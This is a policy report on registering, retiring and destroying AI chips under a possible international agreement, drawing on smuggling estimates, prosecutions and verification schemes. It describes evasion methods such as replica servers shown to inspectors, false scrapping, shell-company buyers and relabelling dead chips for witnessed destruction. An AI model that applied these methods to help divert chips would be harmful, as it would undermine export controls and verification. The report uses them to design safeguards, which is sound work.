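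The newest chips already provide most of the installed computing power. IFP estimated in December 2025 that installed Hopper chips had just over half the capacity of installed Blackwell chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom had shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter. That is about 30 times the computing power of all the A100s sold in the third quarter of 2022.

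Retirements will grow in the same way after a delay. Chips from 2022 will reach the end of a five- or six-year depreciation period in 2027 or 2028, and chips from 2026 in 2031 or 2032. If owners retire them at roughly that age, a register that opened now would record relatively few removals for a few years before the number rose steeply.

### How Morgan Stanley lost track of its equipment

In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage business $35 million for failing to protect the data of about 15 million customers (SEC, *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures*, 2022). Morgan Stanley neither admitted nor denied the findings (SEC, *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC*, 2022). Much of the case concerned retired servers, hard drives and backup tapes. None of this equipment was AI hardware, but the companies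 that handle it do the same kind of work for AI data centres.

In 2016, Morgan Stanley closed two data centres and had a moving company take away about 4,900 devices. The movers had no experience destroying data, so their contract named a disposition firm, which the SEC calls IT Corp A, to wipe and resell the devices. Morgan Stanley was to get 60–70% of the proceeds, an inventory of the devices, a report on what became of them, and certificates for any the firm destroyed.

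IT Corp A logged the devices it received in a database that Morgan Stanley could open at any time, but nobody at Morgan Stanley looked at it. Early in the project, the movers stopped using IT Corp A and began selling devices to another company, IT Corp B, without telling Morgan Stanley. The database entries and certificates of destruction then stopped.

IT Corp B could have wiped the drives, but it believed that someone already had. It gave the movers "certificates of indemnification", which confirmed only that it had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of loss. The movers emailed these to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. Morgan Stanley did not read them, and it paid the movers for wiping that nobody had done.

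In October 2017, a consultant in Oklahoma told Morgan Stanley that drives bought at an online auction still held its data. Morgan Stanley bought those drives back and recovered another 14 from a different buyer in June 2021, but most of the drives from the two data centres are still missing. Its only evidence that 8,000 backup tapes were destroyed is an email IT Corp B sent about 18 months after the event. IT Corp B wrote that it had sent the tapes to be burned and that the lot number Morgan Stanley had quoted was not the one it used.

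Even a genuine disposal was hard to verify. In 2017 the movers supplied a certificate for 61 destroyed servers, and Morgan Stanley asked for a new one that listed each of the 244 hard drives inside. The serial numbers on the new certificate did not match Morgan Stanley's records because each drive had several serial numbers and the two companies had recorded different ones. By then nobody could check the drives, and Morgan Stanley resolved the mismatch only with information from the manufacturers. A chip register could have the same problem if one company recorded the number on a circuit board and another recorded the number on the module attached to it.

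The firm also lost devices that never reached the auction site. After retiring about 500 small servers from its branch offices in 2019, it found that four were missing. In 2021, it searched its older records and found that another 38 were missing. It had not documented what happened to this equipment, so a loss could go unnoticed until someone compared the lists.

Resource Recycling reports that the Treasury Department had fined the firm $60 million before the SEC's fine, and that a $68.2 million settlement required it to hire an outside company to look for the lost devices.

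Morgan Stanley learned of the auction sales only because a buyer found customer data on the drives. A buyer of a wiped AI chip would have no such reason to contact its former owner.

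## How chips pass from declared owners into undeclared use

A retired chip can still be used by someone who appears in no record. The best evidence of chips leaving their recorded owners comes from US export controls. Since 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, and it refuses licences for China by default, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade. To get around these controls, smugglers have to move chips away from the buyer named in the sales records, and anyone diverting chips under a chip agreement would have to do the same. The comparison is imperfect because buying and selling these chips is legal inside China, and the final users include ordinary universities and companies.

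Export rules also change, so a shipment that would have been smuggling in 2025 might get a licence in 2026. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that lets the US government license exports of chips up to the level of NVIDIA's H200 case by case, and estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips.

Most documented cases involve new chips that smugglers bought through intermediaries. The evidence about retired chips is thinner, and much of it comes from anonymous traders.

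### Three drains from a register

Suppose 100 of an owner's 1,000 registered chips end up in undeclared use. In *false scrapping*, the owner reports that the 100 chips were destroyed but keeps or sells them. In an *unreported sale*, the owner sells them and nobody updates the register. With a *vanished buyer*, the owner reports the sale correctly, but the buyer then closes down or moves the chips without telling anyone.

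| Drain | Seller's chips: registered / on site | Buyer's chips: registered / on site | Who could explain the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False scrapping | 900 / 900 | No entry | The seller and whoever signed the destruction record |
| Unreported sale | 1,000 / 900 | No entry | The seller |
| Vanished buyer | 900 / 900 | 100 / 0 | Possibly nobody |

False scrapping requires someone to lie. A sale may go unreported through carelessness, as when Morgan Stanley's movers sold its old equipment to a company the bank had never heard of. When a buyer vanishes, the seller may be honest and may even have checked the buyer's papers.

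### How many chips smugglers have moved

The best-known estimate is by Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), CNAS had guessed that the total for 2023 would be in the hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands.

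Grunewald and Fist split smuggling into two routes and broke each into factors, such as the number of vendors and the number of chips each vendor sells in a year. They took ranges for these factors from press reports, weighted the two routes by probability and combined them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reuses the vendor part of this model, with 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 who each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, give 120,000 chips a year. The low ends give about 8,000 and the high ends 1.8 million, with most of the uncertainty coming from the number of chips each vendor sells.

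Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips. The listings are good evidence that a market exists, but this total is too uncertain to establish its size. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings are probably fake and that large deals would not appear online. Several brokers may also have advertised the same stock.

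Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power was smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The first adds up the chips that court cases and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI discounts this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The median result is 530,000 H100 equivalents. The second method, based on vendors and their sales, gives 700,000. Epoch AI averages the two, with more weight on the first, to get about 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

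| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total chips | Total H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

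The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in parentheses, as Epoch AI compiled them. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, projected the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025, so it is no surprise that those two estimates agree.

Epoch AI's first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Its median estimate of that share is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Since 25% of 530,000 is about 130,000, the discounted cases seem to amount to roughly 130,000 H100 equivalents. The same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, but only about 160,000 at 80%. Two sets of allegations make up almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. The two methods also draw on some of the same press reports, so averaging them makes the final range narrower than it should be.

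One of those two large cases is essentially a material balance. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA's own survey of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000, more than a third, unaccounted for. The missing chips may have gone to China or may be somewhere NVIDIA did not look, and Epoch AI's model allows that none were smuggled. C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed has a network of owners who may have ties to China.

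Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The IAEA compares senders' and receivers' records of nuclear material in the same way. The $3.2 billion difference is only suggestive, because customs offices can attribute the same goods to different countries. C4ADS found 50 individual shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China. It considers these figures almost certainly too low.

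### What prosecutors allege

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, with diverting the company's servers. Epoch AI identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

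Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas, with serial number labels, where the company was supposed to be storing the real servers. The manufacturer audited the company in August 2025, and the defendants allegedly later reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. An inspector who only counted the servers and read their labels would have found nothing missing. Chips can therefore disappear even when their buyer can still be found and inspected. The IAEA checks for dummy fuel assemblies to guard against the same kind of substitution.

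Grunewald and Fist cite a simpler case from The Information, a technology news site. A Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian shell company, and a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold them in case NVIDIA inspected. The chips went to China some weeks later. Any inspection during those weeks would have found genuine chips at the declared address.

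Some checks worked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a Thai company. During a compliance review, the seller noticed that nobody from the Thai company was on the emails. The chipmaker then could not verify the final user, and the sale fell through. A second order, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, also failed.

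Guilty pleas are the clearest proof of smuggling. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that in October 2025 a Texas company and its owner admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of these chips as having reached China, so the dollar figure overstates how much got through.

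investingLive (2025) reported charges over H100s that a California company allegedly sent through Singapore and Malaysia. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips, and described an NVIDIA manager as the central figure. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of another California company owner in October 2026.

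None of these cases depended on a false report of scrapping. In most, the named buyer was not the real one, so they most resemble the vanished buyer. This pattern partly reflects where investigators look, since manufacturers and the Commerce Department check the buyers of new chips, but nobody routinely checks whether chips reported as scrapped really were.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes 400 A100s that allegedly reached China through a Florida front company between October 2024 and January 2025. NVIDIA had released the A100 more than four years earlier, so some of the chips may have been second-hand. The department does not say whether any were, and the charges do not depend on it.

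### The thinner evidence about used chips

The most direct report of retired chips reaching China is DIGITIMES's *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban*. Industry sources told the Taiwanese newspaper that large volumes of retired high-end equipment were arriving from overseas after Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the H20, a weaker chip NVIDIA designed to satisfy US rules. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* adds that firms were taking A100s and H100s out of old systems and using them to build cheap inference machines. Tom's Hardware relies on DIGITIMES, so the two articles amount to one report, based on unnamed sources and with no count of chips.

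Public purchasing records are firmer evidence, but they rarely show whether a chip is used. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. One state institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised NVIDIA distributor. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*.

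These A100s could have come from at least three sources. NVIDIA sold the model lawfully in China for about two years before the ban, so a Chinese owner may have resold them. Smugglers may have brought them in new, or a foreign data centre may have retired them. Only the last case involves a foreign owner's retired stock, and the purchasing records do not distinguish among the three.

Many Chinese buyers want chips newer than those being retired. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* draws on more than 100 tenders and academic papers from a period when NVIDIA could not legally sell the H200 in China. One county-owned company sought 384 H200s. A tender doesn't prove that the buyer received the chips, but several universities reported research done on H200s they already had.

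Repair volumes also give some indication of how many restricted chips are in China. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen small companies there that fix restricted NVIDIA chips. One repaired up to 500 a month, and another said it could handle 200. Owners use these companies because NVIDIA cannot legally service the chips in China. The larger of the two charges $1,400 to $2,800 for a typical repair.

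Repair capacity is of little use for estimating the number of chips in China until someone measures failure rates there. At full capacity, the two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which suggests that 20–50% need it each year. At those rates, the two firms could serve a stock of 17,000 to 42,000 chips. The stock would be about 93,000 at the 9% fault rate from Meta's Llama cluster, and 840,000 at 1%. Even with measured failure rates, the calculation could not separate smuggled chips from those imported before the ban.

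A broken chip, or part of it, can return to use without anyone lying. An owner might truthfully report that a chip had failed and sell it as scrap, and a repair shop might then put it back to work. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware review outlet GamersNexus, found independent shops in China that salvage valuable components from dead circuit boards of banned GPUs.

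Someone could deliberately report working chips as scrapped. IT Brew (2024) quotes Sahota, an AI author, on a hypothetical employee whose company has ordered 1,000 chips. The employee reports 80 as defective, keeps them and resells them in China. A failure rate of 8% might not attract attention. The company, also deceived, would pass the false figure on to a register in good faith.

### What happens if new chips become harder to divert

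Stricter checks on new chips would probably push buyers towards used ones. Prices in China already suggest this. James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight chips, that is about $10,000 a chip, including its share of the rest of the machine. Three months earlier, Cao and colleagues found the larger version of the A100 on sale for $5,800. An owner outside China who has written off these chips could therefore find a buyer willing to pay well above the ordinary second-hand price.

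The rewards for diverting the newest chips have risen even more. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in 2024. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, November 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million for B300 systems. Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported servers priced at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. Such large premiums suggest that enforcement is making chips scarce, but they also give smugglers a reason to try more difficult routes.

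A used chip passes through fewer checks than a new one. In the failed Thai order, the server company reviewed the buyer and the chip maker made its own enquiries, but when a chip is resold, the maker may never hear about it. Used chips may also pass through several small firms, any of which could close. Grunewald and Fist note that setting up a shell company takes hours or days, while investigators can need years to uncover what it did. At the time of their paper, one US export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia.

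The stock of used chips will also grow as retirements follow sales. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose owners retire chips equivalent to 1 million H100s in one year, 2.5 million in the next and 6.25 million in the year after that. If 5% of each year's retired computing power passed into undeclared use, the losses would be 50,000, 125,000 and about 310,000 H100 equivalents. The last figure is nearly two-thirds of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China in 2025.

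The same growth rate also makes old chips matter less by comparison. If owners retired chips after five years, annual sales of computing power would have grown by a factor of 2.5⁵, or about 98, in the meantime, so the chips retired in any year would have only about 1% of the computing power of the new chips sold that year. With retirement after three years, the share would be about 6%. The 310,000 would still matter for an agreement meant to stop anyone from secretly assembling a certain amount of computing power, but they would matter less for one meant only to stop a state from overtaking its rivals, as long as growth continued. If growth stopped and owners only replaced what they retired, chips retired after five years would eventually match new sales in computing power.

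Owners may also sell chips long before they are old. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that thousands of B300s, among NVIDIA's newest chips, were up for sale after a new US rule on remote access to chips, and that one vendor in Shenzhen also sold to Russians and Iranians. A change in the law can therefore bring nearly new chips onto the second-hand market within weeks. A register would have the most transfers to record at such times, because many owners are selling at once.

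## When a chip counts as beyond use and how its destruction is checked

Many retired chips still work or could be repaired, so a register could not safely remove a chip just because its owner had retired it. It would need a test for when a chip is beyond use.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban the largest AI training runs and track the chips used for them. The treaty would count broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until an international technical body certifies their destruction. Nuclear waste rules are more lenient, and whether chips need the stricter rule depends on how hard it is to return a retired chip to use.

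### The cost test applied to chips

The IAEA applies a cost test when deciding whether nuclear material is practicably irrecoverable. The natural equivalent for chips is to compare the cost of repairing a chip with the cost of buying another that does the same work.

By this test, a broken H100 is usually recoverable, because the larger of the two Shenzhen repair companies charges at most about a tenth of the price of a new one for a typical repair. An old V100 would not be, because repairing it would cost about 17 times as much as replacing it. BNN Bloomberg reported that the other company charges about 10% of a chip's original price, which would be $1,000 for a V100, and a working second-hand V100 cost $60 in March 2026. That ratio is more than even the tenfold margin that the IAEA's experts wanted for plutonium.

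This test would count a broken V100 as beyond use but keep a working one on the register. That is defensible only while working V100s are cheap. If an agreement made used chips hard to buy without a record, their black-market price would rise, and broken ones would be worth repairing again.

According to Hogue and colleagues, the experts' underlying principle was that recovering the material from waste should be less attractive than getting it in other ways. A state that cannot buy chips openly has few other ways to get them, so it might pay for repairs that no company would consider. A physical test would be harder to dispute than a price test, and the obvious one is whether the processor itself still works.

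### What survives in a failed accelerator

An H100's processor is a single piece of silicon, called a die, that measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Hopper H100 SXM5 Pictured*. Repairing a broken circuit inside the die is impractical, but most of the parts around it are easier to fix.

The board has to supply the die with up to 700 watts. According to Tom's Hardware, the circuit that regulates this power has 32 inductors and 61 power stages. A fault in one stage could stop the accelerator while leaving the die unharmed. Repairing such a circuit is ordinary electronics work. The larger Shenzhen company grew out of a firm that had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It can check that repaired chips are fit for a data centre in a test room with space for 256 servers, or about 2,000 chips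 at eight to a server.

High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is harder to replace. According to Yole Group, NVIDIA mounts the H100's memory and processor die together on a slab of silicon called an interposer. In the newer B200, TechInsights (2025) found eight stacks of memory packaged with the processor silicon. Each stack has eight memory dies on top of a controller. The Chinese repair companies offer to diagnose and fix memory faults, but that may mean something simpler than replacing a whole stack.

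Some evidence suggests that people can remove the memory and use it elsewhere. *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, a SemiWiki forum post, quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis on memory that entered China packaged beside a cheap processor. Buyers could then melt the solder and remove the memory. SemiAnalysis suspected that the packager had used weak solder to make this easy. A real accelerator isn't designed for easy removal, so salvaging memory from one would probably ruin more of it.

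The memory in scrapped chips may be worth salvaging. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that Chinese manufacturers could make enough of it in 2026 for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100, or 4.8 million stacks at eight per accelerator. A batch of 100,000 scrapped B200s would contain 800,000 stacks, a sixth as many. If half of those survived removal, they could go into 50,000 new accelerators, although none of the scrapped chips would run again. A register of accelerators would not reveal that the memory had been reused. This is presumably why the draft treaty bans the salvage or resale of components unless the technical body authorises it.

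The network links are the fast connections that let many accelerators work on one model. Staff can replace a bad cable, connector or switch, but they cannot repair a fault in the die. A chip with such a fault may still run any model that fits in its own memory. Without links, it is poorly suited to training a large model but still works well for answering requests with a small one.

| Part | Can someone replace or repair it? | Use if the rest of the accelerator is dead |
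|---|---|---|
| Processor die | No | None if the die is dead; otherwise it can work again once the fault around it is fixed |
| High-bandwidth memory | Sometimes, with difficulty | Could go into another accelerator |
| Power circuits and board | Yes | Spare parts for repairs |
| Network links | Yes, outside the die | Spare parts for repairs |

Parts from some failed accelerators can also be used to repair others. Suppose an owner scraps 100 modules, 60 with faulty boards and 40 with dead dies. A workshop could use parts from the 40 good boards to revive up to 40 of the 60. The owner would have reported all 100 failures truthfully, yet as many as 40 chips would be back in use. A report that an accelerator has failed is therefore a weak reason to remove it from the register, though a confirmed report that its die has failed is a much better one.

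### From switched off to destroyed

A retired chip can end up in several states, and they differ in how much work it takes to bring the chip back.

| End state | What a return to use requires | What an inspector would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off in its rack | Power | That it stays off, continuously |
| Stored | A server, power and cooling | Seals, cameras and regular counts |
| Disabled in firmware | The unlocking code, or a way round the lock | That the lock works and nobody has tampered with it |
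| Board broken, die intact | A repair or a donor board | The same as for a stored chip |
| Die destroyed | A new processor | The destruction itself, once |

The easier it is to return a chip to use, the longer the checking has to continue. The draft treaty allows chips to be kept switched off, and requires it when the technical body cannot tell what a group of chips is doing. Inspectors or approved equipment must then verify continuously and indefinitely that the chips stay off. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, so such monitoring is possible on a large scale.

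A lock in a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, could in principle disable thousands of chips without anyone touching them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and places enforcement built into the chip among the least mature. One proposed design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up no more than half a percent of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build such features, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

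Most chips retired in the next few years will lack such a lock. The draft treaty's commentary expresses hope that engineers could add security features to existing chips in one to two years if someone were already tracking them. But even a chip with an excellent lock belongs on the account, as retained waste does, because whoever issues the unlocking codes could bring the whole stock back into use in an afternoon.

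The order in the table is also not fixed. Repairing a broken board is harder than undoing today's firmware locks, but for a workshop it could be easier than undoing a well-designed lock of the kind Ansari describes. Only the last state is clearly different, because once the die is in pieces, the owner needs a new processor, and the factories that make advanced ones are few enough to monitor.

### Why wiping a chip does not disable it

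Companies already have detailed standards for retiring computer equipment, and it would be convenient if a chip agreement could use them. The best-known American standard is Special Publication 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced the 2014 version in September 2025.

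The standard exists to keep data secret. In their July 2025 draft of the revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard state that the concern is the recorded data rather than the device that holds it. They set out three methods:

| Method | What it does | Can the device still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites the data or resets the device, which stops simple attempts at recovery | Yes |
| Purge | Makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory | Potentially |
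| Destroy | Makes recovery equally infeasible and ends the device's use for storage | No |

One way to purge a device is to delete the key to its encrypted data, which typically takes a fraction of a second. The data stays on the device, but nobody can read it. This is ideal for a company that wants to sell its old drives, but it achieves nothing for an inspector, because the hardware works as well as it did before. An H100 that has been certified as sanitised can start training a model the same day. The data on an accelerator is also a minor concern, because its main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, whereas NIST's guidance is mostly about devices that retain data without power.

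Destruction is closer to what an inspector needs, but the draft aims to make data unreadable, while an inspector needs to know that the chip can no longer compute. The draft lists disintegrating, burning, melting, pulverising and shredding. It advises against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because modern devices store data so densely that a fragment may still hold something readable. A processor is easier to disable, because a die cut in half no longer works. An H100's die would be about 28.5 mm on a side if it were square, so a shredder that cut everything into 2 cm strips could not leave one whole. A memory stack is only about a centimetre across and could fit inside such a strip, though the shredder might still break it.

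The draft also warns that bending a device or shooting a hole through it may leave parts of it readable. For an accelerator, however, drilling through the die would be enough, and an inspector could see the result with the naked eye. A hole through the board beside the die would look just as destructive, but a repair shop might be able to fix it in an afternoon.

A chip agreement would therefore need its own standard, specifying which part to destroy. It could not take its techniques from the final text of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. According to NIST's announcement, the revision removes nearly all the technical detail and instead refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard their organisation has approved.

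### Baker's elimination facilities

Baker offers the most developed account of how inspectors might check destruction, in an appendix on verifying chip inventories. The hypothetical agreement described there allows data-centre chips only at production sites, data centres, storage facilities and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. An elimination facility is a declared site that destroys chips nobody will use again, for instance to recycle their metals. Baker uses the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, and says it is not a policy suggestion.

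Baker is concerned that someone at the facility could report chips as melted but keep them. To guard against this, Baker suggests having inspectors present while staff follow a specified procedure, and using surveillance equipment that runs unattended. Alternatively, the agreement could require owners to store chips for a set period before eliminating them, so that the chips would be useless or obsolete by then.

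The best evidence that an object was destroyed comes from an inspector who watches it happen, but confirming that it was the right object is harder. An owner could use the trick that the smugglers allegedly used with replica servers, buying dead accelerators cheaply, putting the labels of working ones on them, and letting an inspector watch them melt. An inspector can ask for a short test of a working chip before it is destroyed, but has to rely on markings and earlier photographs to identify a dead one. Chips that owners report as already dead are therefore the weakest point in the procedure and deserve the closest look.

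The staff costs would be modest. An inspector who spent 30 seconds on each chip could check 960 in an eight-hour day, so a million chips a year would take about 1,040 inspector-days, or five people working full time. Functional tests would take longer, and travel could easily cost more than the checking, which is an argument for having few elimination facilities. In Baker's rough estimates, much of the economic burden of inspecting data centres comes from interrupting their work, which would not happen at an elimination facility.

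Cameras cost less per batch and can record at night, but someone has to review the footage, and a camera pointed at a shredder's opening will miss a chip that leaves the building by another door. To detect a missing chip, the operator would have to count the chips entering the room and compare that count with the number the footage shows going into the shredder.

Retired chips can also be kept in compulsory storage for a waiting period instead of being destroyed. Baker includes a waiting period, but not witnessed elimination, in a combination of measures that appears able to detect each attempted violation at least 90% of the time. This makes sense because inspectors can keep checking stored chips like any others, and a chip stolen on the last day would be obsolete. However, a government that decided to leave the agreement could seize and reinstall the stored chips, which it could not do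 if they had been destroyed.

The delay also costs the owner money. V100s are now about eight years old and nearly worthless, and H100s will reach that age in 2030. An owner who retired an H100 in late 2026 and had to hold it until 2030 would probably lose nearly all of its resale value.

| Check | Assurance | Cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's certificate alone | Low, because the owner may be lying or misinformed | Very low | None |
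| Unattended cameras | Moderate, if counts match the footage | Equipment and reviewers | A constant view of one room |
| Inspectors present | High, if they can confirm each chip's identity | Staff, travel and tests | Visits to sites where no models run |
| Compulsory storage | High while the checks continue; afterwards it depends on obsolescence | Warehousing and lost resale value | Visits or cameras for years |

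Using inspectors and cameras together looks like the best value for large batches of recent chips. It is also less intrusive than it sounds, because an inspector at a shredder learns how many chips a company is discarding but nothing about its models or customers. Storage is a sensible fallback for places that inspectors can rarely visit, although it would depend on chips becoming harmless with age.

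The checks must be more thorough if even a small number of missing chips would matter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, but the draft treaty requires monitoring of any group with more computing power than 16 H100s. Two ordinary servers hold that many, and someone could steal them in an afternoon if security were lax.

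### Whether age alone makes a chip harmless

If old chips became harmless with age, a register could drop them after some number of years, and nobody would need to witness their destruction. There are good arguments for this.

Newer chips do much more computing with the same electricity. According to Yole Group, the H100 offers up to six times the computing performance of the A100. It draws 700 watts against the A100's 400, so it does up to 3.4 times as much work per watt. Epoch AI counts an H100 as about three A100s, which would reduce that figure to 1.7. The H100's advantage per dollar was similar, between 1.6 and 3.3 times, at Akash Network's average rental prices in November 2026.

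The gap is much larger over longer periods. Matching one B200 on the smaller of Cao and colleagues' two models takes 36 V100s. At up to 300 watts each, they would draw nearly 11 kilowatts, compared with about one kilowatt for the B200. Their electricity would cost roughly $9,500 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The larger model takes nearly 400 V100s, which would raise the annual cost to about $105,000.

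The largest training runs have also outgrown old hardware. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a stock of chips that could train a leading model today would supply about a thousandth of the computation needed to train one five years from now.

But a diverter does not have to compete with the leading companies. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work, a V100's peak speed is about an eighth of an H100's. By this measure, Cao and colleagues' cluster of 128 second-hand, eight-year-old V100s roughly equals 16 H100s, the limit above which the draft treaty requires monitoring. The cluster would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026, less than a twentieth of the roughly $500,000 that 16 new H100s cost in 2025.

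According to the draft's commentary, 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations, the level at which training requires international approval, in 7.3 days. This assumes that they run at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which the V100's AI circuits do not support. At half their own peak speed, the 128 V100s would take about two weeks. They would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft bans training outright, while the H100s would need two. These estimates overstate the speed of both kinds of chip, especially that of old servers on slow networks. Even so, the V100s would be about half as fast as the H100s, which is still fast enough to be a concern.

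Running a finished model is easier than training one. People still rent A100s for useful work, and some of that work could be what an agreement was meant to prevent.

Better algorithms also make old chips more useful. Ansari names gains in algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to any control based on computing power. Suppose, for example, that the computation needed for a model of a given ability halves every year. A task that would take a stock of old chips eight months in 2026 would take the same chips one month in 2029. The draft treaty partly allows for this by setting its training limits below the level its drafters consider dangerous and by letting the technical body lower the 16-chip limit, perhaps to eight.

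An agreement meant only to keep rivals equal could still release chips from its controls at a certain age. This would be unsafe if the agreement aimed to keep a specific capability out of reach, because the parties might change their minds about which chips are harmless after the chips had scattered and become hard to recover.

A workable compromise might resemble the IAEA's rule for loose waste, which limits both the concentration and the total amount. Owners could remove chips below a certain performance from their declarations without witnessed destruction, but only until the computing power released this way across the country reached a cap. A cap of 1,000 H100 equivalents, for example, would cover about 8,000 V100s. Regulators would have to revise the cap as algorithms improved, probably always downward.

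### The cost of shredding chips that still work

Compulsory destruction would waste a lot of useful equipment. Shredding 40,000 working H100s at the used price of $18,500 each would destroy $740 million in resale value, though the same number of V100s would fetch only $2.4 million. Some of the loss would fall on buyers who cannot afford new chips, such as university groups and small cloud companies. Manufacturers would use more energy and materials to make replacements, and recyclers can recover metals from a shredded board but none of the work that went into making the processor.

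Existing practice favours reuse. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise that wiping may be a better choice than destruction when the environment, the price of the device or reuse is a concern. A chip agreement that required shredding would push companies away from reuse. It might also lead them to retire chips earlier. Baker and colleagues point out that if inspectors came to rely on security features inside chips, owners might have to replace chips that lacked adequate features, even if they still worked.

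The environmental case for keeping chips in use is weaker for the oldest ones. Running 36 V100s in place of one B200 uses about 11 times the electricity for the same work. After a few years of heavy use, generating the extra electricity could well do more harm than making the new chip, especially where the electricity comes from coal.

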